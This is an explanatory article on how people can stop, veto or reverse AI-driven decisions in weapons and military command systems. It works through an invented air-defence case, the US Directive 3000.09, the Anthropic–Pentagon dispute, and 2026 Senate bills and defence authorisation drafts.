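# Human override of AI decisions in weapons and military command systems

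## What does it mean to override an AI decision in a weapon or command system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence in weapons, where software can find, track and strike targets, and in command systems, where it sorts information and proposes targets or plans to the people in charge. A person overrides one of these systems by stopping, changing or reversing a decision or action it has already produced. People can override some systems until the last seconds before impact, but cannot override others once someone has switched them on, either because engineers built them that way or because distance, speed or enemy jamming of the radio link prevents it.

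Governments, officers and campaign groups have argued since the early 2010s about how much room a weapon should leave for human override, and the argument continues in 2026. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report on a US targeting doctrine, approved in April, that gives AI a larger role in choosing targets. At present, an operator always takes the first step. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of the same Bloomberg story, the doctrine allows for a move to systems in which AI takes that step while a person watches. A Pentagon official said that the technology now in use does not select or strike targets by itself.

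"Decision" is a loose word for what these AI systems do. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood (2026)) points out that such machines execute processes and have no agency. A machine's decision is therefore an output, such as a label, a choice of target or a command to fire, that will have consequences unless somebody intervenes.

### One engagement from start to finish

In an invented case that illustrates the steps, an air-defence battery (a radar, a launcher and the software that connects them) guards a fuel depot outside a port city. One captain supervises it from a cabin. Attack drones hit the port earlier in the week. Tonight an ambulance plane is flying towards the city at about a drone's speed, and its transponder, the radio device that identifies it to others, has failed.

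The radar detects an object thirty kilometres out, and the software opens a track, a running record of its position, speed and heading. To identify the object, the software compares the track with stored profiles and labels it a hostile drone. It then selects the track as a target, ahead of two others, and assigns an interceptor missile to it. A person or the software approves the shot. The launcher fires, and about twenty seconds later the missile reaches the aircraft.

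The captain could step in at nearly every point. While the track is new, she can turn a camera on it. Once the software labels it, she can call air traffic control and change the label. She can remove the track from the target list or refuse the shot. After launch, she may still be able to order the missile to destroy itself if it has a receiver. Stepping in early is much more likely to work, because correcting the label removes the error at its source, while an abort depends on a radio signal reaching a fast missile within seconds. Before any of this began, other people drew the zone in which the battery may fire and decided how closely a track must match a profile before the software calls it hostile.

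Whether a human "controls" the engagement depends partly on which of these steps one counts. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, as an example. The pilot's radar picks up a track, and the pilot establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar and works out how to intercept the target. A human makes the most important decision, which is to release the missile, but takes no part in choosing its course. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, similarly argues that the Pentagon should define human judgment across the whole engagement and stop fixating on what an operator can do after the weapon is activated. That seems right about where judgment happens, but it doesn't help the ambulance plane if every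 early judgment was reasonable and the label is still wrong.

### Consent, veto and no control

The captain's battery could run in three modes. Under consent control, it fires only after she approves the shot. Under veto control, it counts down, say for twenty seconds, then fires unless she stops it. Under no control, it fires when its conditions are met, and she cannot stop it.

Most writers describe the same arrangements in terms of a loop. In a widely used 2012 definition from Human Rights Watch, quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), weapons with a human *in* the loop select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". When a human is *on* the loop, in Wood's wording, the system carries out engagements without human input, but a person has a persistent power to override it. When humans are *off* (or *out of*) the loop, nobody can guide or override the system after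 deployment.

Air defence systems already use both consent and veto. The Washington Times (2024), drawing on a 2017 US Army journal article, describes an example of each. Israel's Iron Dome detects rockets and predicts their path but leaves the launch to a person. Systems on US Navy ships track and fire on anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft without a human order, but a human can override them.

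The two modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the captain hesitates, looks at another screen, or loses her connection to the launcher, a battery under consent control doesn't fire. The ambulance plane survives, but so would a real drone on its way to the depot. Under veto control, the battery destroys either one. A military choosing between the modes is therefore choosing which mistake it would rather make when its people are slow to respond, and that choice may differ between a depot at the edge of a busy city and a ship alone at sea.

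The loop vocabulary hides some of this. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, objects that it wrongly suggests continuous human oversight, which many ordinary weapons have never had after launch. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) adds people "near" the loop to those in and on it, and finds no clear standard for how much involvement is enough. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that writers use terms for control interchangeably. A single term can also mislead when one machine allows different kinds of control. The captain's battery might need her consent to fire on anything the size of an aircraft but allow her only a veto against small drones, so her control would depend on how the software classifies the target.

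### Five acts with one name

"Override" covers at least five different acts, and a system that permits one of them may not permit the next.

| Act | What the captain does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a recommendation | Rejects the software's proposal to fire on the track | The hostile label stays, so the proposal may come back |
| Vetoing a pending action | Stops the countdown before launch | She must act before it runs out |
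| Aborting an engagement under way | Orders the missile in flight to destroy itself | The missile needs a receiver and enough distance left |
| Switching the system off | Shuts the battery down | The depot loses its defence, and a missile already in the air may fly on |
| Undoing an order already sent | Cancels a hostile report that the software has passed to a neighbouring battery | Every recipient must get the cancellation and act on it in time |

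The need to cancel an order that has already gone out arises mostly in command systems. A weapon error happens in one place, but a command network can copy a wrong label to other batteries, aircraft and headquarters within moments. Even if the captain's own launcher is safe by then, another unit's may not be.

Rules and proposals tend to call for only some of these acts. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University, calls for field supervisors who can both override a system's recommendations and halt sequences already running. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for timely intervention and deactivation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for, among other things, clear procedures to activate and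 deactivate system functions. A battery with only a reliable off switch could meet that last demand and still kill everyone on the plane if the missile had already been launched.

A built-in stop differs from a human override. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, found two kinds of control in the 2012 version of the same directive. "Control by design" relies on testing, legal review and training before anyone uses the weapon. The "finger on the button" is a last resort in case something goes wrong. Their second category includes a requirement that a weapon end an engagement, or prompt the operator for more input, if it cannot finish in the time its commander intended. If the weapon ends the engagement on its own, no person has overridden anything. If it prompts the operator, a person makes a new decision, which is closer to consent.

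### What a real override requires

To stop a launcher from mistakenly shooting down a plane, a captain needs the authority to stop the shot, information showing that it is a mistake, time to act on that information, a working channel to the launcher, and a launcher that carries out the command. A person can override a machine's decision only when all five are in place before the decision takes effect.

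A rank or a line in a manual is not enough to give an operator the authority to override. *Reentering the Loop*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, observes that armies buy these systems because they process information faster and more accurately than people, and that this also makes people distrust their own judgment when it differs from the machine's. They may also wonder who will be held responsible if they step in and turn out to be wrong. If the captain stops the shot and the track really is a drone, the depot burns and she is responsible for the decision. Firlej and Taeihagh found no specific guidance in the 2012 directive on how an operator should use the power to override, so someone in her position has to guess what her superiors will later consider reasonable.

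The captain needs information that could give her a reason to disagree with the software. If she sees only a red symbol and the words "hostile, 94 per cent", she knows what the software has concluded but not whether it is right. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, also from West Point, calls real-time override structurally fragile because, in fast-moving conditions, operators have the same gaps in information as the system and far less capacity to process data. This objection is strong when the captain has only the software's information, but weaker when she has a source of her own. The phone line to air traffic control may therefore be more useful to her than a better display.

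To override an AI decision, a person needs enough time to notice a problem, think and act. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Devitt quotes, argued in 2012 that whoever verifies a target and starts lethal force must have sufficient time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result. The INSS paper on armed conflict adds that the machine must signal each anomaly recognisably and early enough for someone to respond before the consequence. An alert that the transponder signal is missing helps the captain at thirty kilometres but not after impact.

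The channel is the cable or radio link that carries her command. The last condition is that the launcher's software, at the far end, must rank a stop above a fire command that arrived earlier, even when other parts of the system have failed. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), a design proposal for command systems, treats all these conditions as a matter of architecture. It asks that authorised people can reject an output without breaking the workflow and can see which model, data and rules produced it, that doubtful or grave cases go automatically to a higher level, and that no model output can directly trigger force. Taken literally, the last demand forbids veto control, including for the Navy's ship defences. One can want people to hold real authority without going that far, but the proposal does show how much of an override engineers settle long before an operator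 uses the system.

### How a decision becomes nonoverridable

A nonoverridable decision is one that no person can stop before it takes effect. Firlej and Taeihagh describe the clearest case, Weapon A, in which a person frames the task at the outset, the weapon picks the specific target, and nobody can then reverse the choice. The captain's battery becomes a Weapon A from launch onwards if its designers gave the interceptor no receiver. An advantage of making a weapon nonoverridable by design is that anyone who reads the specification can see that it is.

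A battery designed to allow human override can also become impossible to override in practice. Jamming can cut the link between cabin and launcher, or forty drones can arrive together, each with its own twenty-second countdown, leaving the captain half a second per track. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that the places where communications fail are among those where autonomy is most useful, but also where a human fail-safe is weakest. Much then depends on the weapon's link-loss behaviour, which is what engineers programmed it to do when it loses contact. If the launcher holds fire, it protects the plane but exposes the depot. If it continues under its last instructions, nobody can override any later shot.

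The hardest cases to recognise are decisions that are nonoverridable in effect. The link and the button work, and the countdown is long enough to press the button, but nobody in the operator's position could use it sensibly. Firlej and Taeihagh's Weapon B comes close, since it differs from Weapon A only in giving the operator a very short time to veto. They leave open whether a human controls such a weapon, because the answer depends on the conditions in which she can actually use the veto. A fair test for the captain's battery is whether a competent officer, with that screen and those seconds, could have told the ambulance plane from a drone. If not, the button adds little except a person to blame. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) says that a human placed in a system that allows neither the time nor the awareness to intervene "never was in control".

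Consent control can fail in the same way. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike exercises little if any judgment. INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes a slower version in command systems, where people still formally make the decisions, but the pace of operations and the way the software ranks and frames information narrow their choices.

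An article from the Modern War Institute argues that when a system under veto control finishes an action before a human can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, and the commander is responsible for the consequences of a decision she never made. That is persuasive if the commander believed the veto would work, but less so if she switched the battery on knowing the veto would fail, because she then decided to accept whatever the battery would do within its limits. Devitt builds on this possibility with an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to settle their medical treatment before they lose the ability to choose. People would study a system in simulation, slowed down or speeded up to a human pace, and authorise its actions in advance.

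### Meaningful human control

The control that people ought to keep is usually called meaningful human control. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013. He called on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons and wanted the effort to centre on a robust definition of such control "over individual attacks", but Article 36 itself offered little definition. *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper by Cook from the US Air Force's Air University, argues that the standard is useless and potentially harmful without refinement, and proposes assessing weapons by time, geography and discernment.

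The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a fuller theory in 2018 with two conditions. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. If the battery's software works from speed and heading alone, it cannot respond to the captain's overwhelming reason not to shoot down an ambulance, so the battery fails the tracking condition. It also fails the tracing condition if nobody who designed, approved or switched it on understood that its profiles misclassify light aircraft as drones.

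Neither condition explicitly requires an override. If a machine fails to track the captain's reasons, a working veto can let the captain act on them at the last moment. But a machine that responds well to those reasons might satisfy the theory without a veto.

Wood disputes the tracking condition with the example of a thermostat set to 72 degrees Fahrenheit in his office. He forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit and may fall ill if the room is too cold. The thermostat fails to track this moral reason, yet Wood thinks it remains under his control and that the fault is his. He concludes that people can control an off-the-loop weapon through the limits they set before deploying it, and that versions of meaningful human control that require supervision during the attack amount to unstated bans. On this reasoning, whoever switched on the battery under a medical flight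 path is to blame for the ambulance plane, and the lack of a veto does not show a lack of control. The argument does establish that control and override are different. But limits set in advance cover only the cases that somebody foresaw, and a failed transponder may not be one of them.

Some military writers prefer to speak of command. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots whose title begins with the same words as Devitt's chapter, argues that armed forces assign responsibility through orders, delegated tasks and agreed limits, and that an emphasis on direct supervision and the ability to intervene fits poorly with this. At the UN, the experts' group on autonomous weapons has switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood attributes the change to some states feeling that the older phrase had become too political, and thinks both phrases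 express the same idea.

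## How do US rules treat weapons with and without an override?

US policy does not require every weapon to have an override. Whether an autonomous weapon has one mainly affects how senior the Pentagon officials who approve it must be. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. The department's leaders issue directives to their own staff and forces, so later leaders can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 several senators proposed putting much of the 2023 directive into law, with additions of their own.

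### Three definitions

The directive classes weapons by whether the weapon or its operator selects the target. Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack. A weapon is *autonomous* if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The air-defence battery from the previous section is autonomous when it counts down for twenty seconds and then fires at an object its software has labelled hostile, even though the captain can veto the shot.

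Her veto makes the battery an *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system*, a subclass of autonomous weapons designed to let operators intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a drone sent to attack any tank of a given model, such as the T-72, is autonomous because the drone selects the targets.

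Under the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, operators must be able to intervene even when the weapon system fails, and its glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. Together, these passages suggest that a battery isn't operator-supervised if jamming disables the veto. However, the definition sets no minimum time for an operator to intervene and no limit on how many countdowns she can watch at once. Forty drones arriving together could overwhelm the captain without changing the battery's classification.

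### What the directive requires about stopping a weapon

The directive's central standard is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The glossary does not define that phrase. A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the area, time and kind of target, so the standard doesn't by itself require an override. Some narrower provisions come closer to requiring one.

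One of the rules requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. This should prevent a drone from moving on to the next valley after unsuccessfully searching its assigned one for an hour. It probably wouldn't save the ambulance plane, because the battery would mislabel the plane and shoot it down within the permitted area and time.

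US rules require clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and a reliable off switch can meet that requirement. They also require the system to show operators plainly which actions are theirs and which are the machine's.

The broadest duty comes from the "governable" principle, one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020 and that the directive applies to weapons. It requires the department to build AI with the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Taken literally, this could require an abort link on every missile with an AI seeker. But the principle doesn't specify who must be able to deactivate a system, or whether they must be able to do it during an attack. The department could also comply by withdrawing a faulty type of missile from service. This weaker reading fits better with the rest of the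 directive, which accepts homing missiles that nobody can recall after launch.

The department also accepts some risk of error. The glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's aims. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. An engineer who leaves out an abort link because it would make a missile easier to jam can therefore argue that this is consistent with the policy, provided the remaining risk is acceptable.

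### Who selects the target, and who can stop the weapon

Whether a person selects the target is a separate question from whether a person can stop the weapon. The table applies the US definitions to four weapons. "Under way" means after launch for a missile or drone, and after the crew has switched on automatic fire for a ship's gun.

| | A person can stop it once it is under way | Nobody can stop it once it is under way |
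|---|---|---|
| **An operator selects the target** | Switchblade 300, a small US attack drone that its operator can wave off before impact: semi-autonomous | Javelin, a US anti-tank missile that homes in on the vehicle its gunner locked on to: semi-autonomous |
| **The weapon selects the target** | Phalanx, a gun on US Navy ships that fires on incoming missiles until its crew orders it to stop: operator-supervised autonomous | Harpy, an Israeli drone that in its original form searches an area and dives on any radar it detects: autonomous, without supervision |

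US rules classify a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, not by whether a person can stop the attack. Neither a Javelin nor a Harpy can be stopped in flight, but the Javelin is semi-autonomous because a soldier chose the tank it attacks. Phalanx counts as autonomous even though its crew can stop it from firing. They cannot call back rounds already in the air.

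The directive explicitly classifies fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous. This includes missiles that lock on only after launch, provided their users rely on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the "acquisition basket", the space the seeker searches when it switches on. Suppose a ship's captain fires a missile at an enemy destroyer, and during the missile's ten-minute flight a tanker sails into the basket. The seeker may pick the tanker, and if the missile has no receiver, nobody can stop it. The missile is still semi-autonomous, because the classification depends on what its users intended and how carefully they fired it.

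Drawing the line here makes sense because a named person decided to attack a particular ship, and commanders have long known how to judge that kind of decision. But the classification doesn't reliably show whether anyone can correct that decision, which matters more to the tanker's crew than who selected the destroyer.

### When an override spares a weapon senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US military, sign both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

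The directive exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (objects, not people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel
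- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming

An override exempts a weapon from the two rounds of approval only if the weapon is used for defense and fires only at objects, not people. A drone that hunts tanks behind enemy lines needs both rounds even if its operator can reliably veto any attack. So does a supervised gun that protects a base by firing at people.

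Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and a legal review, and officials should document why each exemption applies. Commanders need approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover. For example, the captain's superiors would need the senior officials' agreement before her battery could fire on the crews who launch the drones.

Before development, reviewers verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will end an engagement or obtain input when it can't stay within its limits, and that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they verify that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The checks don't cover whether anyone can abort an attack, so the three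 officials may approve a weapon that nobody can stop if they are satisfied with its limits, testing and accuracy.

The department can also skip the review in cases of urgent military need, when any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. Congress kept this power in the defence act for fiscal 2026 but required the department to report waivers to Congress, which gives legislators a chance to object but not a veto.

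### Two weapons on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. It asks whether:

1. an earlier approval covers the weapon, or its users intend it only as a semi-autonomous weapon
2. it is an operator-supervised system that defends platforms or installations with people in them, against objects, during sudden or massed attacks
3. it is an operator-supervised system that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects
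4. it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects

A yes to any of these sends the weapon to the ordinary purchasing process.

In veto mode, the captain's battery would need no senior review, even if nobody had approved it before. It is not semi-autonomous, because the software selects the targets. But the answer to question 2 is yes, because the captain supervises the battery, the drones it targets are objects, the attacks come with little warning, and the depot has staff. Medical flights over the port don't change this result, because the chart has no question about civilians nearby. A version that fires only with the captain's consent would pass on question 1. If the designers removed her veto and let the battery fire by itself, it would fail all four questions.

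The second weapon is a hypothetical attack drone. It flies 300 kilometres, searches a rectangle of desert for mobile missile launchers and destroys the ones it finds. It has no radio, because the enemy could jam or trace the signal. It selects its own targets, attacks rather than defends, and uses lethal force, so the answer to every question is no. Three officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding.

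The drone would still need review if it had a satellite link and an operator who could abort the attack, because it still wouldn't be defending anything. The link might, however, help persuade the reviewers.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, aircraft and vessels to ensure that, if communications failed or weakened, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. An armed drone that lost its pilot's signal could finish an attack the pilot had ordered but could not start looking for another target.

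The 2023 text omits that sentence, but the omission may matter less than it seems. Under the 2012 version, a weapon that fell outside the rule could still go ahead if senior officials approved it. Under the 2023 version, a drone intended to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, and any weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior review unless another exemption covers it. The outcome is much the same under both versions, but the 2012 text gave engineers a plain instruction they could test, while the 2023 text relies on a definition that depends on what the weapon's users intend.

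One small change of wording made the rules stricter. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that couldn't finish within its intended time had to end the engagement or "seek" more human input before continuing. The 2023 text requires it to "obtain" that input. A weapon that has lost its link can request input but can't receive it, so it must end the engagement. The 2023 text also adds limits on area and other constraints to the time limit. However, the requirement applies only when the weapon can't stay within its limits, so a disconnected drone that is still within its time and area limits may continue.

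The newer directive also widens the exemptions for supervised weapons. The 2012 exemptions covered weapons defending staffed installations and onboard weapons defending crewed vehicles and ships. The 2023 version adds networked defence, in which the weapon is located away from what it defends, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Networked defence makes it harder to judge whether the captain can stop the weapon, since her veto must pass through more links to reach a launcher fifty kilometres away. Neither version exempts weapons that select people. The 2012 text excludes humans as targets, and the 2023 text limits the exemption to weapons that target materiel.

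In 2012, the Deputy Secretary could waive the requirements of the senior review except for the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception. The armed services still have to carry out legal reviews under a separate paragraph, but an urgent waiver now removes the senior officials' check that the legal review has been done.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines or unexploded ordnance. Some of these are hard to override. A sea mine may stay in place for months with no link to anyone, and malicious software can spread beyond the control of the people who released it.

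The 2023 version also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", an entry that was not in the 2012 list. This matters most for decision-support systems. Software inside the captain's battery that ranks targets is part of a weapon, so the directive covers it. Software at headquarters that ranks five hundred possible targets for next week's air strikes is probably not a weapon system. If it isn't, the directive's duties on human judgment, clear displays and deactivation don't apply to it, though the department's AI principles and the law of war still apply.

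### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, argued publicly over these gaps. Anthropic's terms for supplying Claude prohibited the department from using it for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

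Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. When the company refused to drop its terms in late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

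Anthropic and the department were arguing over a limit that US law did not contain. Under the directive, an unsupervised autonomous weapon is lawful to build if senior officials approve it, so "any lawful purpose" can include one. The department reasonably objected to settling how a country fights through private contracts. Anthropic also had a fair point that the alternative was a policy the department could rewrite by itself. Both points are arguments for legislation. Three of the four Senate bills described below deal with both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

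### Four Senate bills

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in June 2026. They differ most in how firmly they require an override and in how they would treat weapons that lack one.

| Bill | Means of stopping a weapon | Jamming or a lost link | Autonomous weapons without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Operators can intervene or terminate "when appropriate given system design" | Fail-safe for manual control, with the same qualifier | The Pentagon's test director must certify them |
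| Schiff | Procedures to terminate and disable all functions | No engaging targets that an operator has not selected | Two rounds of senior review |
| Coons and Reed | A human means to disengage or deactivate | Testing against interference | May be exempt if judged safer and no committee objects |
| Gillibrand | Authority and "practical ability" to override | Fallback procedures | Banned, with a few exceptions |

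Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, S. 4682, on 4 June. The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" to include the ability of a commander or operator to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force "when appropriate given system design". It repeats that qualification in its design rules, which apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A sceptic could say that engineers can avoid the duty by leaving out the receiver for override commands, since an override would then no longer be appropriate to the design.

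But the qualifier also keeps the bill from amounting to a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without human supervision. Before the department fields such a weapon, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees the Pentagon's weapons testing, must certify that it allows for ultimate human responsibility. Without the qualifier, the director would have to certify that people can supervise a weapon that works without supervision, which would be impossible. As written, approval depends on how strict the director is. To help the director, the bill requires, among other things, tests in which a mock enemy jams, spoofs and disrupts communications.

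Kelly's bill would also create a central register of incidents, modelled on the reporting systems that airlines and pilots use. Units would have to report every case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired, as when a captain stops a shot at an ambulance plane. These reports would help people learn how often overrides prevent mistakes, which is hard to learn from accidents alone. Operators could also report poor displays or unreliable weapons without fear of reprisal.

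Four days later, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, S. 4697. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to propose, rank or engage targets. Designers would have to provide clear procedures for trained operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". This requirement is broader than the directive's duty on deactivation because it covers every function. The bill still doesn't state how quickly a termination must take effect, or whether it must apply to a missile in flight.

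The bill restores the 2012 rule on lost links and extends it from semi-autonomous weapons to autonomous ones. If communications fail, an uncrewed platform may not select and engage individual targets, groups, or "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not already selected. On a strict reading, an operator must have picked each individual target, so a disconnected drone can attack almost nothing new. On a looser reading, an operator who selected "mobile missile launchers" before take-off has selected the class, and the drone may go on destroying them. The bill also leaves unclear whether the rule covers a weapon that never had a communications link.

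Schiff's bill keeps the directive's review exemption for supervised local defence but withdraws it if the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The captain's battery would therefore need senior review if it fired over a port city, and reviewers would have to certify that it can tell military targets from civilian ones in crowded surroundings. This may be the bill's most useful provision for the ambulance plane, although it has nothing to do with an override.

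A separate clause could take much of that away. Most of the bill's requirements don't apply to certain defences if there is too little time for a person to authorise each shot and death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. The clause lists systems used only against incoming rockets, missiles and similar munitions, and then "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters probably meant defences against drones, but the words could also cover drones themselves. Under the first reading, the captain's battery might qualify during a massed attack, but with medical planes overhead it would be hard to argue that a death was unforeseeable.

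Under Schiff's bill, tests "may" also examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the machine's recommendations. The other testing rules use "shall", so only this test is optional. If officials skip it, they could confirm that the override works without learning whether an operator under pressure would use it in time.

Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island wrote the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" and AI as far as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight. Operators would have to retain a way to intervene and disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The bill would turn the "governable" principle into law and settle one of its uncertainties, whether a person must be able to intervene.

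The bill also sets two risk levels for weapons in an attempt to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". At level 1, a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at level 2 it would pose a moderate to high risk. The bill doesn't specify how much judgment either level requires, so an officer who knows that the battery is at level 2 still doesn't know how long the captain's countdown should be.

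The bill's most unusual provision would let the Secretary of Defense exempt from its main requirements a weapon that no operator continuously monitors. The Secretary would first have to find the weapon safer and more reliable for its task than verified alternatives that people supervise continuously. The Secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, any one of which could block the exemption by objecting within thirty days.

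The exemption process has much in its favor. The department would have to compare a weapon without continuous supervision against one with it, which the directive doesn't require, and elected officials would have a say. The comparison is the weak point, because the Secretary would have no baseline if the department had never verified a supervised weapon for the same task. Committees would also have a month to judge technical evidence selected by the department, and a lack of response would count as consent. Even with an exemption, a separate clause would still forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

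The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, S. 4656, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, is the strictest of the four. It would forbid the department to develop, buy, field or use autonomous weapons, with exceptions for supervised local defence against objects, the interception of surface-to-air missiles, and non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Semi-autonomous weapons would remain legal. The bill would ban my hypothetical desert drone even with an abort link. It would also ban a supervised system that protects an uncrewed ship, unless one of the exceptions applied.

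Gillibrand's bill also comes closest of the four to meeting the conditions for a real override. It would require that the people accountable for a high-consequence AI system have the "authority and practical ability to pause, override, deactivate, or terminate" it, as appropriate to the application. "Practical ability" should rule out a system that has a working override button but leaves no time to press it. The department would also have to specify in writing when an override is called for, so the captain could rely less on guessing what her superiors will later think reasonable. These duties would extend to software that recommends targets for lethal attacks, which the directive probably doesn't cover.

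The drawback of this approach is that it locks today's judgment about autonomous weapons into law. If an unsupervised weapon turned out to kill fewer civilians than a supervised one, the department could use it under the Coons and Reed bill but would need a new act of Congress under Gillibrand's.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, and senators often use it for proposals that would struggle to pass on their own. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons and AI largely follow the Coons and Reed language, including the duty to ensure appropriate levels of human judgment. The draft also requires systems to enable commanders and operators to exercise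 "ultimate human" responsibility, which is nearly word for word the central requirement of Kelly's bill. How much this adds depends on whether the draft also includes Kelly's qualifier about system design.

House lawmakers focused on software that helps plan attacks. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft had a section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, a broader group than weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, took the proposal to mean that the many AI decision-support systems the Pentagon had used to plan strikes in the war with Iran now need governance as well. He said planners had moved beyond "proposing a kill chain to go blow something up" and were giving the software broader questions to decide.

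The House passed its bill on 22 July. In October, the Center for American Progress still urged Congress to include robust limits in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Both chambers published versions that day, and the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) indicates that they had not settled everything.

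The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has several sections on autonomy in its first two titles, which cover buying and developing weapons. Section 113 concerns standards for networked, autonomous systems that physically destroy small drones, which would fit the captain's battery. Section 226 covers operational autonomy for uncrewed surface vessels, and section 241 calls for a plan and report on drone-centred formations and autonomous capabilities. No heading in those two titles mentions human judgment, an override or Directive 3000.09.

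That is not enough to conclude that the negotiators dropped the Senate committee's rules. A section headed "standards" may contain a duty to provide an override, and the House subcommittee had placed its own AI policy in section 1513, which belongs in a much later title. It is still unclear whether the human-judgment requirements and the controls on decision-support software survived the negotiations.

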